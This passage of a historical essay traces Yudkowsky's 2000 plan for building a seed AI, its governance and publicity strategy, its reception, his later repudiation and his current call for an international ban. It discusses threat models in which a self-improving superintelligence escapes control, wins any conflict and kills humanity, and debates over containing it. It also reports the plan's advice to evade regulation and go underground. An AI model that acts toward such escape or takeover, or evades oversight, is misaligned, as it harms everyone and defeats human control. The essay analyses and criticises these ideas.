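A nonprofit must have a board of directors, and Yudkowsky dreaded that the board would lose its nerve. With a seed AI almost ready to run, donors who had never quite believed in it might start meddling in the design, perhaps demanding unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Yudkowsky answered the question of who should decide how to program the last AI with "Well, me, of course." His more general answer was whoever knew the most about the seed AI, since that person would settle any other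 question about its architecture.

Yudkowsky argued that the AI's goals are an engineering question, and that treating them as a political question lets everyone claim a say in them. If Singularitarians (people who work to bring the Singularity about) could vote on the goals, he saw no principled reason to exclude the board, the government or television commentators. He also argued that a vote would not spread power, because the power would pass to whoever decided who could vote. He accepted that the engineers might make mistakes, but he thought political control would be worse, and that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

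The right to leave would protect the engineers from the board. Their contracts would let them resign together without penalty, and they could take the code because it was open source. The Institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and departing staff could take its contact lists, which would make it easier to set up a rival institute. They would still need a major funder, and the board would keep its ordinary power over their pay. Yudkowsky wanted only to limit the damage a bad board could do.

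Everyone on Earth would have to live with the result, but almost none of them would have any say in it under this arrangement. The engineers' technical knowledge doesn't justify that, because knowing which goals an AI would pursue reliably, and what would follow, doesn't settle whose interests the goals should serve. Avoiding suicide is also a low standard. It excludes futures that the engineers would not survive, but allows futures that they would enjoy and most other people would hate. The engineers are protected from the board by their right to leave, but the plan has no safeguard against the engineers themselves.

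Yudkowsky's worry about meddling is reasonable, since a board that did not understand the system could easily make it more dangerous. But this only justifies letting the engineers veto designs that won't work, not letting them choose the goals, which is a much greater power.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion document with the same date as the plan, came closer to addressing the public's interest. In the April 2001 revision, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity "belongs to humanity", and he refused the name Singularitarian to anyone who wanted a private Singularity. Singularitarians had to be willing to share whatever fate they expected most people to meet, so they could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too. This answers a charge of selfishness but gives other people no say.

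### Publicity

The plan's publicity was meant first to recruit founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers. Yudkowsky guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to find one person who would help, or perhaps 100 if the readers already took advanced technology seriously. The plan therefore started with outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science fiction magazine *Analog*. A "Silicon Crusade" would then try to win over Silicon Valley through magazines like *Wired*. The campaign would turn to the general public last, and only if necessary.

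Yudkowsky thought the project should perhaps avoid becoming a public policy issue before the Singularity, if it could. He had already dropped an earlier scheme to run the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have given regulators and protesters an obvious target. The plan also called on supporters to oppose AI regulation, and to evade it if it passed. But he doubted that the idea could stay within a friendly minority for long. He expected everyone to hear of it eventually, so he considered the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" to be "somewhat moot".

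Yudkowsky used a scale of "shock levels" to measure how much future technology a reader was comfortable with. The highest, level 4, was the Singularity. He advised writers not to raise a reader by more than two levels at once. A magazine article would therefore be mild, the websites it mentioned would go further, and the full argument would appear on pages like the plan, which only committed readers would reach.

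To keep this from becoming deception, Yudkowsky proposed a rule of "invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave out content, but the article's logic and emotions had to stay the same once the reader learned the rest. Someone who later read everything should not feel that the first article was a lie, and the writer must not state anything he did not believe or appeal to feelings he would not act on himself.

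A writer who expects superintelligences to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule is allowed to write vaguely about transhumans helping humanity and let readers imagine something gentler. He must not describe a group of modestly enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because he does not believe in that future. He also must not get readers attached to the prospect of a wonderful future and then use that attachment to persuade them that there are no risks.

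This is stricter than most publicity, but it depends on Yudkowsky's doubtful judgement that the gentle picture and the extreme one contain the same benefits, risks and moral structure, and differ only in how shocking they are. Many readers would see a plan to take the planet apart as a different proposal from a plan to help people, and would want to know which one they were supporting. The test also relies on readers going on to the whole story, and he expected most of the first audience to stop at the article. Together with the hope of avoiding public debate, this strengthens the objection about who gets a say, because people can't object to a plan they have heard only in its mild form.

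### Reception in 2000

Yudkowsky announced the plan to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, with a link to a 403-kilobyte single-file version and the words "Welcome to the millennium." According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, subscribers to the Singularitarian mailing list had already heard about it in September 1999, under the title "Creating the Singularity".

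Few people seem to have replied to the plan itself. By 3 January, John Grigg had praised it as a "magnum opus" and wished Yudkowsky luck. Grigg quoted the passage about assemblers spreading in secret, and joked that taking control might "upset the powers that be". Yudkowsky replied that he knew, and that he was writing a section called "The Last Minute" to deal with such issues more fully, but the version of April 2001 has no such section. Yudkowsky also thanked another reader for pointing out that he had left the "Draft Edition" notices in place.

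The tougher criticism came in the autumn, in arguments about superintelligence that did not mention the plan. Eugene Leitl's *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), dated 18 September, responded to Yudkowsky's idea of using superintelligence to bypass the dangers of nanotechnology. Leitl demanded proof that an AI would still obey its original constraints after growing by many orders of magnitude. He asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances, given Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. He also wanted evidence that human programmers could build a seed AI without evolutionary methods, which would make the result harder to control.

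Leitl's use of Gödel proves less than he suggested. No method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but programmers can prove things about a program they have written with proof in mind. His underlying question was still a good one, because Elisson was meant to rewrite itself repeatedly and the plan does not explain why any goal or precaution would survive.

Two weeks later, James Rogers complained that most schemes for the Singularity had plans for developing an AI but hardly any for releasing it safely, which he called "grossly negligent". He wanted contingency plans like those for a military operation, and strict limits on the AI's computing resources until those plans were ready. He thought a constrained AI would still be useful enough to raise money for moving people off the planet, and he wanted to watch from a safe distance.

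Brian Atkins, by then a director of the new Singularity Institute, answered on 2 October that there would be no "Turing Police" to find and contain all the AIs that hackers and scientists would dream up over the next twenty years. He thought escape into space in that time was very unlikely, and denied that the Institute planned a careless release. His first point resembles the plan's argument about nanotechnology, that careful people holding back doesn't stop others from going ahead. It is a reason for the Institute to hurry, but not an answer to Rogers about what the Institute would do if its own AI went wrong.

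The dispute on 4 October was about dates. Andrew Lias thought it foolish to predict the Singularity by any given date, since it might come in 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. He feared that the Singularity would leave him behind or destroy him, and said he would probably lobby to prevent or delay it if he saw a workable way. Leitl replied within hours that people could surely assign probabilities. His own estimate peaked slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2050. Leitl was a severe critic of Yudkowsky on safety, but his most likely date was close to 2020, when the plan expects AI if nobody speeds it up.

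### The Institute and the obsolescence note

By then Yudkowsky had changed his strategy. On 18 May 2000 he released "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", a new version of his 1998 design, and told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The document was 180 kilobytes long and still incomplete. He hoped to take a printed copy to that month's Foresight gathering.

On 27 July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Georgia. The Institute later described the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. Yudkowsky had written in the plan that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as a founder, and had advertised for someone with more charisma and organising talent. The Institute's early money came entirely from individual donors, the source he had preferred.

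Timelines dates the document's first obsolescence notices to 1 September 2000, eight months after publication. The surviving copy, last modified on 25 April 2001, opens with a note that much of the document is out of date. According to the note, starting an AI industry might be unnecessary, the Institute did not then plan to use open source, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. The sections on setting up an institute were obsolete because one now existed.

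According to the note, these changes came largely from a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The note does not mention any new danger. If the problem turned out harder than expected, the old strategy would remain a valid fallback.

This reversed one of the plan's basic claims, that no single project with realistic funding could develop a mind. The change fit his reasons for openness, which were mostly about getting enough labour. But open source had also been part of the safeguard on the AI's goals, because it guaranteed that engineers who left could take the code. The note includes no replacement for that guarantee.

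Yudkowsky also changed his forecast. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected the Singularity in 2035, then in 2025, and now expected it in 2008. Yudkowsky, writing as the Institute's research fellow, replied on 17 January that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined all of humanity pooling its computing power.

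His second reason was that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs an enormous number of them working in parallel to do what a fast processor could do one step after another. This cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If computing speed doubles every two years, hardware would take about 20 to 27 years to improve that much, which is enough to explain the whole shift from 2025 or 2035. But the lower estimate brings the date forward only if hardware was the obstacle, and nobody had yet shown that the software would work.

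He also thought nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected and that commercial AI had improved. His last reason was that he now asked when he needed to act to get something done before the Singularity. That is a sensible way to set a deadline, but it isn't evidence about when the Singularity will happen. In the plan he had distinguished the two, saying that 2010 was a target and not the most likely date.

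The Institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001. In an announcement published by the Foresight Institute, it said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman intelligence. The Institute was also starting to promote "Friendly AI" (AI designed to be benevolent) to other projects.

### Flare after the plan

Flare outlived the strategy that had given it most of its purpose. The Institute formally launched its development on 23 July 2001, under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. On 5 August, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that the milestones for seed AI "have nothing to do with Flare". He still considered the language necessary, but only as a more powerful programming tool.

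Yudkowsky's first milestone was to get the parts of the AI working separately. The second was to make them produce a single "choreographed" thought, whose content the programmers had chosen in advance. After that, the AI would have to form its own concepts. Programmers might build in symbols for "three billiard balls" and "three", delete "three", and see whether the AI could form it again in a simulated world where the concept was useful. The concept of "number" would come later and be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could be taught tic-tac-toe partway through this work.

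All of this belonged to the first of three stages, in which the AI would reach general intelligence while modifying itself only in unintelligent ways, much as Eurisko had. In the second, it would use its intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself from Flare into machine code. In the third, people would teach it, or give it more hardware, until its skills reached human level and the Singularity followed. Yudkowsky thought runaway self-improvement would most likely begin late in this process but warned that it might start in the first or second stage. He believed he knew enough to bring it about but did not know how much of that knowledge was necessary.

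In the plan, Flare was meant to bring users, credibility and volunteers to an AI industry. A private team needed none of these, so Flare became only a tool for building the AI, which the AI would eventually discard. The Institute acquired the flare.org domain in December 2001 and, according to Timelines, cancelled the project in 2003.

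## Repudiation and later judgements, 2001–2026

In 2000–2001, Yudkowsky revised the plan's strategy but not its moral assumptions. He replaced the open-source industry with a private team because he thought seed AI had become easier to build, and he kept the old strategy as a fallback. He still believed that a superintelligence would work out for itself what was right. He gave up that belief gradually and described how in a series of essays in 2008.

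### The moral argument for building any superintelligence

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky set out the argument he had relied on since 1997. He did not know whether life had a meaning, by which he meant goals that are right for any mind. If such goals existed, humans still disagreed about them and needed a superintelligence to find them. If none existed, no outcome was better than any other, so building a superintelligence was no more wrong than doing anything else.

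Let *p* be the chance that real values exist, and *G* the gain from building a superintelligence if they do. If they don't, the gain is zero, so the expected gain is *pG*. As long as *G* is positive, building is the right choice however small *p* is. By the same argument, a warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone gave no reason to stop, because it implied either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right. This helps explain how Yudkowsky could call humanity's treatment by the Powers a coin flip in 1999 and still want to hurry. In the plan, he doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI.

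The claim about real values confuses discovering what is right with doing it. A program could work out how good each action is and perform the best one. Reversing a single sign in its code would make it perform the worst one, with the same knowledge and intelligence, so *G* could easily be negative. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are correct, the reversed program does not make moral judgements in the full sense, but it is just as dangerous.

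The claim that nothing is lost if real values don't exist fails for a different reason. Parents want their children to live, whether or not that wish would persuade a superintelligence. Even if no values bind every mind, some outcomes are still better than others for the people who live through them, so the zero in the formula is wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.5, a good outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth −1. The original argument gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which favours building. But if an AI that discovers the real values has only an even chance of following them, and destroys us otherwise, that case averages 0. If an AI that finds no real values also destroys us, the total becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.

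### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

Yudkowsky began working seriously on AI morality in 2000. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled justifying this work as a precaution for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The resulting work appeared on 15 June 2001, seven weeks after the last edit to the plan.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He included systems far beyond human ability, so he ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, and he made the cautious assumption that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

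Yudkowsky illustrated Friendly behaviour with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side was safer. It would not need separate instructions for every situation. The example works because the parties share an aim, and he admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting real dispute that was as clear-cut. Where people want different things, the AI can't determine whose wishes should prevail just by learning more facts.

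He also considered an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the Solar System into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story knows the behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise. This comes close to repeating the old mistake, because an AI could understand the judgement perfectly and not act on it. But Yudkowsky now treated getting the AI to act on it as an engineering problem, and devoted most of the document to goal systems that might solve it.

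Another chapter argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, and that it is absurd to expect an AI to rebel as oppressed humans do. This is a good answer to the usual film plot, but human kindness is also a product of evolution, so the same reasoning gives no reason to expect an AI to be kind by default.

His view of policy hardly changed. He marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) as harmful, and selective support as helpful.

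### The essays of 2008 and the disavowal

Looking back, Yudkowsky thought that the contingency plan had let him avoid admitting a large mistake. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described conceding a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and adjusting his strategy each time. By 2001 he had dropped the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. He later thought he should have stopped at that point and reconsidered everything he had built on it. Instead he gave up the open-source project but continued to hurry, and the Institute still intended to start coding as soon as it had enough money. Even in 2002 he was not sure that his 1997 strategy would have failed.

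In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, published the next day, Yudkowsky traced the break to the moment he understood the idea of an optimization process, something that steers the future towards particular outcomes. If an AI is such a process, greater intelligence makes it better at reaching its goal but does not correct a bad one.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the end of September 2008, is about what would have happened if Yudkowsky had succeeded. He concluded that he could have done everything he thought he was supposed to do and still died of his mistake. Only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe would have saved him, whereas in the plan he had argued that waiting would get everyone killed.

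These memoirs are sometimes harsher on his early work than the record justifies. Yudkowsky wrote that he had formed his strategies of 1996–2000 without considering Friendly AI at all, and had treated movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". Yet the plan required precautions in Aicore Two and Three, and he had discussed hostile Powers on the Extropians list, so he had seen the danger but found an argument for disregarding it. He admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he couldn't stand to read his old writing and was unsure of the order of events.

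He did not name the plan in his account of the rearguard action. His closest reference was to "his 1999 idea of an open-source AI Manhattan Project" made of self-modifying heuristics. This fits the plan's open-source effort but not its careful sequence of stages.

On his personal website, Yudkowsky disavows everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes the plan. He asks readers to regard it as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he does not share. In an older version of the disavowal, he described most of his early writing as horrifically obsolete and called 2002–2003 "an iffy call". The cut-off also covers *Creating Friendly AI*, where he had begun to correct the error. In the obsolescence note he had changed only his methods, but with the disavowal he gave up the plan even as a fallback.

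### From building superintelligence to banning it

Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build superintelligence. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

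Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make modern AI. An automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, shapes the system's reasoning by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals in those numbers. They expect training to produce drives that resemble the intended ones only under training conditions, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would use the world's matter and energy in ways that humans would not survive. They expect it to win any conflict, and they think humanity would not get a second attempt.

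In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose an international treaty to monitor powerful AI chips. They suggest limiting unmonitored holdings to as few as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and accept that governments might have to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

In the plan, Yudkowsky had made it a rule that "attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage". He had suggested keeping backups in several offshore locations and, if governments interfered, moving the project to Australia or even China. As a last resort, programmers would go underground and submit their code anonymously.

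A treaty on chips would have had trouble stopping that group, which expected to rent a supercomputer for a few days at the end. It has a better chance against today's AI, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips that are hard to hide. But somebody might learn to train one with far fewer chips, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research into more efficient methods.

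Yudkowsky's new position keeps much of his older reasoning. In both, a technology destroys humanity by default, ordinary deterrence fails, and whoever gets ahead can decide everyone's future. That technology used to be nanotechnology, with AI as the rescue, but is now AI itself.

### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought this resemblance should make people cautious. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He listed past forecasts by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and acknowledged that he had picked the bad ones.

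Garfinkel thought two of the failures were fairly clear. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. In 2001 the Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans, probably in about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also quoted a claim in the 2001 Flare documentation that the language would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

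Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with modest computing power. Garfinkel thought later progress, which depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, fitted Hanson's view better. He conceded that Hanson had praised Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, which now looks like a dead end.

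Critics replied that Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999, and compared the exercise to digging up someone's high-school essays. They also noted that the Institute had called its 2001 forecast "only a guess". Garfinkel had raised the age problem himself, but still thought the example informative because the old belief closely resembled the current one, Yudkowsky had thought hard about it, and 20 is not all that young. He later added that few people of that age start an organisation and spend years acting on such a forecast. Yudkowsky's age is a reason to give the example less weight, but the comparison to school essays understates the effort behind a book-length strategy.

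Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky's disavowal addressed the wrong mistake. In the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky examined why he had taken so long to worry about AI, but not why he had expected nanotechnology so soon or thought his team could build an AI within a decade. Garfinkel is right about the essays, and this is a better objection than pointing out that the predicted dates were wrong, since the reason to forgive an old error is that its author has learned from it.

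Yudkowsky had come closest to an answer about six months earlier, in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) about "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted a seed AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. Yudkowsky said he disliked people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better. In the young man's defence, he said that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on their forecasts. He also thought it had helped the young man to be wrong plainly enough to notice.

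Yudkowsky's later plea that probability distributions were missing does not fit the plan. On the first day of 2000, he published a probability curve for nanotechnology and wrote that beliefs "should be expressed in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". If the curve's tails are equal, it gave only a 2.5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020. Nobody had built an assembler by late 2026, so the forecast was badly wrong. One bad forecast does not show how reliable his probabilities were in general, but it supports Garfinkel's charge of overconfidence.

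The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying under Garfinkel's post, thought that people who break new ground can be expected to have mixed records, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still take the general direction of his views very seriously. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker's probabilities are not necessarily reliable, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

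Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained why the estimated chance of doom matters. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put it at 99.99%. At that figure, work to prevent human extinction in a pandemic makes a difference in only one world in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it makes a difference in half. Ngo's advice is good for deciding whose arguments to study, but someone dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs an estimate of the chance of doom.

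### Forecasts and events

Neither a seed AI nor a nanowar had come by 2010. The AI date was a target, so missing it reveals little about Yudkowsky's skill as a forecaster. But his argument for haste depended on his forecast of when nanotechnology would arrive, which he expected to be ten years before AI if nobody intervened. AI came first, and assemblers still do not exist.

Yudkowsky was much better at foreseeing what people would use AI for. He expected it to catch on as a tool for programmers, and thought that even the first version of Aicore might translate code between programming languages. By 2026 AI was a major programming tool, and engineers were using it to translate large programs.

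Yudkowsky also foresaw people programming computers by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. He placed this near the end of his route and wrote that there was "no way" it would happen before the self-optimizing compiler, but it has since happened without one.

The technology was very different from what Yudkowsky expected. In the plan, he denied that seed AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and expected programmers to write a domdule for each subject. The companies that built today's AI trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and code, using fairly simple learning rules and a great deal of hardware. He had also expected AI to show chipmakers how to use a thousand processors at once. Instead, graphics chips with thousands of small processors came first and made the large networks practical.

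Yudkowsky anticipated the next 25 years of AI better in his plans for what to do if nanotechnology arrived first than he did with Aicore. He proposed designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, to run on the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would allow. Wider searches would make up for its lack of intelligence. He believed that the chess machine Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second when it beat Garry Kasparov, who examined two. He thought this win and human evolution both made brute force worth trying. However, he imagined a designed program that would search for solutions rather than a network that would learn from data.

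Good design still mattered. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. He estimated that modern software could have won the title at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But he found that no practical amount of hardware would bring the old software up to modern standards. Yudkowsky was right that AI needed better ideas, but it did not need the vast amount of hand-written architecture he had expected.

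The plan's decisive step was to build an AI that improves AI. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. A model can suggest an experiment, write the program that runs it and help interpret the results.

Elisson was supposed to rewrite itself, so that each improvement could immediately help produce the next. A model that helps with research does not change its own weights by doing so. Its discoveries improve AI only after somebody uses them to train or run another system, which can take chips, data and months of work. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, this lag acts like the delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction.

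Even if a model helps with research, each gain in ability will not necessarily lead to a larger one. Suppose a model halves the computing power needed for experiments, and experiments make up 30% of the cost of developing the next model. The total cost then falls by only 15%. The process speeds up only if such savings grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

Some researchers still expect an ending like the plan's. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that a future kind of AI might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thought the jump would probably be very sudden even if the AI did not improve itself, and that the AI could gain the opportunity to kill everyone and run the world alone. Byrnes acknowledged that this was wildly different from the history of language models. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario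 based on such models, the same advance takes millions of person-years. Because Byrnes is predicting a different technology, the success of language models neither refutes nor supports his forecast.
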